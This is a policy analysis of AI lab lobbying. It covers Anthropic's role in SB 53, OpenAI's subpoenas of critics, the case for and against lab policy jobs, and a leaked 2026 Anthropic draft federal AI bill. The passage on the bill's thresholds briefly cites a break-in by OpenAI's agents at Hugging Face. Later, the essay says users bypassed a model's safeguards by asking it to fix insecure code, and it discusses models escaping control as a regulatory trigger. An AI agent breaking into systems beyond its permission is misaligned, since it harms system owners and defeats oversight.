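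This is close to what Anthropic had asked for in its July 2024 letter, including the 15-day deadline. The company praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. It also suggested ways to strengthen the law, including requiring developers to give more detail about their tests and letting regulators update the rules.

Critics thought the law was too weak. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, a survey on LessWrong, called the law "particularly light-touch". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* attacked the strategy of starting with transparency and adding binding rules later. It questioned why anyone should expect a much tougher law within a year, as Amodei's own warnings seemed to require, when a modest one had taken almost three years from the launch of ChatGPT.

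In a December 2026 post, Amodei responds to the charge that SB 53 is weak. He says Anthropic had worked on a stronger draft that fed into the bill, but the bill's authors had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be neutral. He says Anthropic made clear at the time that the law was only a start. He also says that its passage then allowed Anthropic to advance stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois.

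The neutrality story is plausible but hard to confirm. OpenAI opposed SB 53, and Meta called it a step in the right direction only after the legislature had passed it. Newsom also had his own reason to sign, because a working group he set up after vetoing SB 1047 had endorsed the same general approach.

Independent reporting supports Amodei on the strength of the Illinois law, SB 315. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the bill has the transparency requirements of SB 53 and the RAISE Act and adds third-party audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. It passed the Illinois House unanimously. CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs* also describes the audits as mandatory. So a weak law in one state led to a stronger one elsewhere, at least in the sense that Illinois built on California's text.

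Anthropic's role is less certain. Transformer reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315, and took this as a sign that neither expected it to be onerous. OpenAI's endorsement also makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic's was decisive. Amodei names no bills in the other five states and does not claim that any became law.

### OpenAI and the subpoenas

OpenAI's conduct over SB 53 looks much harsher than Anthropic's. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small nonprofit Encode, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode had worked on SB 53 and had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure itself. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law ...* (2025) reports that the subpoena demanded all of Calvin's private communications about the bill. Calvin accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit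 with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of the Musk case and meant to preserve evidence. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported a fuller defence that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, posted on X. He wrote that several organisations had opposed the restructuring after Musk sued, and that OpenAI found this suspicious. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's suit, so OpenAI had some reason to ask about its links to Musk. The brief does much less to explain why OpenAI also demanded Encode's messages about a state safety bill.

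Mowshowitz made the same distinction in *OpenAI #15* (2025). Earlier reports had suggested that OpenAI wanted only evidence of ties to Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, which he thought would have been bad enough. He called the campaign "paranoid lawfare" and accused the company of sending Newsom a letter about SB 53 in bad faith. The subpoenas harmed even targets who handed over little. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that another recipient, Tyler Johnston, then tried to buy legal insurance and every insurer refused him.

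Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas in October and acknowledged that he might be risking his career. His post is a clear case of an employee doing what the LessWrong commenter asked of Anthropic's staff. It made the disagreement visible, but OpenAI went on defending the subpoenas. Achiam was not a lobbyist. If his job had been to present OpenAI's views on SB 53 to legislators, the same post would have undercut his own work and made it much easier for his managers to justify removing him.

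### From research jobs to policy jobs

Most of the general arguments about working at a lab concern researchers. In a 2025 post on LessWrong and the EA Forum, Joe Rogero tells software engineers never to work at frontier labs. He argues that the labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that most of their safety work enables or excuses more of that research. The point about capabilities does not apply to policy staff, who don't train models, but they can help a company excuse what it does.

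Rogero's doubts about steering a lab from within apply almost unchanged to policy staff. To succeed, an employee would have to gain influence, avoid adopting the company's outlook, push against its commercial interests and survive the backlash. He thinks the departures from OpenAI show that incentives have already outweighed efforts to change the lab from within. The record on legislation is more mixed. Labs have endorsed some binding rules, though mostly ones they expected to be little burden.

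Rogero's advice on alternatives counts more against lab policy jobs than against lab research jobs. He wants more people in policy and technical governance outside the labs. A researcher who stays outside gives up access to the best models and a great deal of computing power, while a policy specialist can still read bills and advise legislators from a think tank or a government office. The specialist does lose a say in the lab's own position and some knowledge of how the lab works.

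One commenter accused Rogero of selective fatalism, arguing that if a lab has a 20% chance of building superintelligence safely, raising that to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. Another replied that the same work might speed up the lab and leave outside researchers less time. If those researchers had an 80% chance of eventually succeeding, the second commenter estimated, lowering their odds by 0.0025 percentage points would cancel the gain.

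The figure is right if either effort is enough and the two are independent. The overall chance of success is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 84%. Raising the lab's chance by 0.01 points adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 points to the total, and lowering the outsiders' chance by 0.0025 points subtracts 0.0025 × 0.8 = 0.002. For a policy employee, the harm to weigh against the benefit is the credibility they lend to the lab's lobbying, not faster AI.

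A LessWrong writer about to join a lab's safety team made a longer list of reasons for and against working at a lab. Some of them, such as access to computing power and unreleased models, matter little to a lobbyist. Being close to decisions matters a good deal, as does the warning that a person's views may shift without their noticing. The writer also suggests that it may be good for a lab to become more powerful if it advocates good regulation. A policy employee will soon find out what the lab advocates, which a researcher has to take on trust.

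A commenter there doubted that research on catastrophic risk is much use for safety-washing, because a company can win goodwill more easily with research on more conventional subjects. Even if the commenter is right, the argument offers little reassurance to policy staff, because they deal directly with the lawmakers whose goodwill the company wants.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, gave the most detailed defence of taking a lab job in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, and was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He thought the company was probably good for the world on balance, but did not consider this decisive, because a person can do good inside a harmful institution. He wrote that employees should by default expect to strengthen whatever their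 institution does, but that the effects of a particular job can outweigh this. That is least likely in a policy job, where most of the work is advancing the company's position.

Carlsmith also published his disagreements with Anthropic to address the worry that joining signals too much trust in the company. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also thought he might have pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic had, though he didn't know the details of its advocacy. A commenter replied that many Anthropic employees seemed to share such views but that the company's lobbying did not appear to reflect them, and suggested that staff ask the policy team why.

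Readers also questioned Carlsmith about accepting shares in the company. He admitted the conflict of interest and planned to accept the equity for the time being. One commenter thought shares might help a dissenter inside the company, who could tell colleagues that a costly decision would hurt the dissenter's own holdings as well as theirs. Legislators have less reason to give an employee credit for owning shares, particularly when that employee is advising them on a bill that would regulate the company.

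Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated what he could say. The company must approve what he publishes about his own work there, but he can write freely on other AI questions as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He said that if this arrangement stopped working, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. A policy employee could hardly get the same terms, because someone who tells a senator that Anthropic wants a narrow bill and then publishes an essay calling for a stricter one would soon be of little use to the company or the senator.

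## Anthropic's leaked federal bill and the calls to resign, June to December 2026

From June 2026, Anthropic's policy team promoted a federal law that the company had designed and set out that month in the Advanced AI Framework. In an essay explaining the timing, Amodei argued that rules written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the main dangers. He said Anthropic had therefore backed transparency laws first and hoped to use what they revealed to design more precise ones. The framework went further than those laws, calling for mandatory tests, outside audits and a government power to stop a release.

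The bill would have covered companies that had trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and had either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an AI research budget of at least $1 billion. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026) counted five such companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

Mowshowitz gave the framework a lukewarm review in *AI #173*. He called its demands on developers "not ambitious obligations, but sure", and considered its measures for making society more resilient obvious but insufficient. He thought Amodei's essay understated the problem. The proposals already seemed quaint to him, because on 12 June the White House had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline.

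### What the draft bill would have done

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill based on the framework. Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

The draft relied on independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and check the labs' models. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that a lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

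To block the model, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court in Washington and show that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and it had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the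 harm of leaving the model available. He said the text made him "viscerally angry".

The draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would have left child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

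Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both texts required outside evaluators and overrode much the same state laws. But the FRONTIER Act set standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves, and only Anthropic's draft stopped states from suspending a model. Hashim thought Anthropic's text was better on security, models that escape containment, and the automation of AI research. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and by early December no major federal proposal would have overridden stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

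Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, objected most to the bill's provisions on auditors. Without licensing, Bullock argued, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The ban on paying for a particular result would not prevent this, because a lab that disliked a strict auditor could hire a different one next time.

虎嗅网 complained instead that the draft protected the leading companies by making later entrants pay for safety teams, evaluations and reports. This objection is weaker, because the requirements wouldn't apply to a newcomer until it had a very large model and hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue or research spending.

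### Mowshowitz's objections and Cimino's answers

In his first post on the leak, on 17 October, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. The company had some reason for this fear. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance and lethal weapons, and the government had then barred it from federal work and labelled it a national security risk. Anthropic won in court, but the dispute hurt it badly.

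Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on X that weekend. He said that congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that his team had shared a draft with a few of them. He added that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz replied on 20 October in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He accepted that nobody circulates their ideal bill. But he argued that a draft shows Congress what its author is asking for, and concluded that Anthropic would be content with a compromise he found unacceptable.

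This is close to the credibility argument. If the lab best known for safety gives legislators a weak bill, opponents of regulation can use it to dismiss anything stronger as extreme. It is unknown whether any office used the draft that way before the leak.

On preemption, Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and then only narrowly. He cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as areas where federal rules displace state ones. He said some members of Congress would not pass a safety law that left the states unconstrained. He conceded the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut a model down.

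Mowshowitz thought this was better than defending the clause but still unacceptable, because the draft did not set a very strong standard. Calvin's reading supports him, since Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it was under existing law. If so, the states would have given up their powers for a federal power weaker than the one the courts already had, and the draft failed Cimino's own test.

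They disagreed more deeply about how to block a model. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards, but also to guard against abuse of a substantial power. He agreed that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever used the power. Mowshowitz answered that a mistake with frontier AI, unlike ordinary workplace and chemical hazards, might be permanent. He added that even under the workplace law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the other side. Cimino's precedent is therefore closer to Mowshowitz's proposal, in which the government takes the model down first and argues in court afterwards.

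Cimino defended the thresholds by saying that they came from California law, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. In that law, SB 53, they define which risks a company must plan for and report. Anthropic's draft also used them to limit when the government could act. 虎嗅网 found no publicly disclosed AI incident that would have met them. The power might still have been useful, because Commerce would have had to show a future danger rather than a past loss.

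Mowshowitz called the thresholds an old compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. He argued that the balance of power had since changed, partly because of incidents such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The draft also would never have let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what counted as a safe model, as Hashim pointed out. Better wording elsewhere would not fix this weakness. With the state laws gone, only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own forecasts, since Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year.

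### Bullock's charge and Amodei's reply

The dispute resumed in December. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026) reports that Bullock said Anthropic's leaders had always said reasonable things about safety legislation, but argued that people must now judge the company by its actions. Amodei replied on 7 December in the long post that also defended his conduct over SB 1047.

He denied any gap between what Anthropic says and what it lobbies for. In the full text, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese, he describes the leaked draft as a quick attempt to put the framework into legal language. Congressional offices had asked for this, and he told his team to go ahead so that Anthropic would not seem to be posturing. He says the company never meant the draft as a complete package, or even as an opening negotiating position.

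Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. The team had made the text look like a finished bill, and the preemption language was too broad. He had not read the text, because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been one, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

This explains the error but is a weaker answer to Bullock, because legislators received the text from Anthropic and could not have known that its chief executive considered it minor. His reply is stronger on Anthropic's conduct elsewhere, including the state bills it promoted after SB 53, one of them in Massachusetts. He also notes that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse tests backed by a power to block releases, and that nobody had pressed it to do so.

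He promised that Anthropic would support five things in future bills:

- internal risk assessments
- mandatory tests and audits
- evaluators inside the labs with access like an employee's
- waiting periods to slow AI systems that improve their successors
- limits on the pace of development, including blocks on safety grounds

He added that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. Bullock can now check whether Anthropic opposes a bill that contains these measures or backs one that cancels stronger state laws. If it does either, the charge will be much harder to deny.

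Bullock complained that Anthropic had asked for too little regulation, but most of the angry replies objected to its involvement in lawmaking. Amodei's post drew nearly 1.9 million views, and many readers asked why the head of a private company was designing American law at all. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, posted a six-step account of how an industry captures its regulator, beginning with chief executives who draft the laws that will govern them, and put AI at about the third step. His objection would apply even if Anthropic's draft had been strict.

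### Would a court make the regulator stricter?

Amodei admitted to the broad preemption clause but defended the court process. He argued that an agency free to block any model never has to examine the evidence carefully, and may approve too much. He said an agency that must justify its decisions in court becomes more rigorous, so a law that sounds lenient may be strict in practice. He presented this as an observation but named no agency.

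The argument fits a licensing system, in which an agency must approve each model and somebody can challenge an approval in court, but it fits the leaked draft badly. Under the draft, Commerce would have needed a court's permission to block a model but would not have had to justify leaving one alone. An official with a doubtful case would have risked a public defeat by suing and nothing comparable by waiting.

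Suppose evaluators thought a model had a 5% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people within a few years. The expected toll would be 500 deaths, ten times the draft's threshold, but a judge might well find that the danger was not imminent. An official who expected that ruling would probably not file the petition, even if the analysis were rigorous.

The government had wide discretion over Anthropic's models in 2026 and used it to restrict them. This supports part of what Amodei said, and does not look like the behaviour of an agency that approves too much. Earlier in the year, the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more users access to Mythos, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The June directive aimed to halt foreign use of Mythos and Fable (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

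But the June decision was careless, as Amodei would expect. The administration acted on a report from Amazon that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz explained that the trick amounted to asking Fable to fix insecure code, and that two models still available, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, easily found the same weaknesses. A judge would probably have asked why the government had singled out Fable. If the ability was dangerous, officials had been too lenient with the other two models, and if it was not, they had no good reason to stop Fable.

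By October the administration was reviewing models under a framework it had not published. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered. Without knowing that, they also cannot judge whether the reviews are strict.

There is a good case for making the government explain itself to a court, but Mowshowitz's proposal does that too, since a company could quickly challenge a block after it took effect. The choice between the two designs depends on who should bear the risk while the judge decides. Anthropic's draft would leave it with the public, because the model would stay in use, while Mowshowitz's proposal would make the company lose sales, perhaps for no good reason. Where the possible harm is permanent, blocking first and reviewing afterward seems better, although the June shutdown shows that his worry about abuse is also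 justified.

The draft might not even have protected Anthropic from another such shutdown. Cimino said it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, and the White House had used export controls in June.

### How much the policy staff decided

The episode offers a rare look at how a lab policy team divides work with its chief executive. Amodei set the goal and told the team to follow the published framework. Others chose the wording, and he did not check it. Lawyers or other executives may have checked it, since he admitted only that he had not.

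The draft's preemption clause suggests what staff could decide alone, because Cimino and Amodei both said it went beyond what Anthropic intended. A few words in such a clause determine which state laws survive, and the team apparently settled them without the chief executive. Sending Commerce to court, another flaw in the draft, was company policy, since both men defended the idea.

This counts against the critics' premise that staff cannot change what a lab asks for, because here they did change it, though for the worse. The company's stated position was already narrow, so a more careful drafter could have narrowed the clause without winning any internal argument. That is the most encouraging evidence in this episode for someone considering a policy job.

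There is also a less encouraging reading. Anthropic's staff broadly share the safety movement's concerns, yet the team sent Congress a text that much of the movement thought too weak. This could be due to haste, as Amodei says, or to what Hermle calls "anticipatory obedience" to the company's interests. The public record isn't enough to tell which. Either way, Anthropic promised to correct the clause only after a leak let Bullock, Calvin and other outsiders read it.

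### Resignations and calls to leave

The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* reported the resignation, along with an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, that the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10%. Hubinger considered current models low-risk, however. Coxon's resignation is weak evidence about lobbying, because it came a month before the leak and Coxon was not on the policy team.

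Yoshua Bengio's essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* appeared on 8 October, eight days before Politico published the draft. The advice in its title applies to lobbyists as much as to engineers. So does the worry about evaporative cooling that readers raised against Akash in 2024, which the leaked draft makes more concrete for policy teams. If the people most concerned about safety leave, the company loses some of the reputation that critics say it exploits, but the people who draft the next preemption clause may be less likely to notice that it is too broad.

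Employee pressure grew in November. Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

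That debate is mainly about training and release, which policy staff do not control, but it affects what they write. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover a model the company keeps for its own research. Amodei has promised to support internal risk assessments, which leaves his policy team to work out when those assessments must happen, who sees them, and what the government can do if the results are bad.
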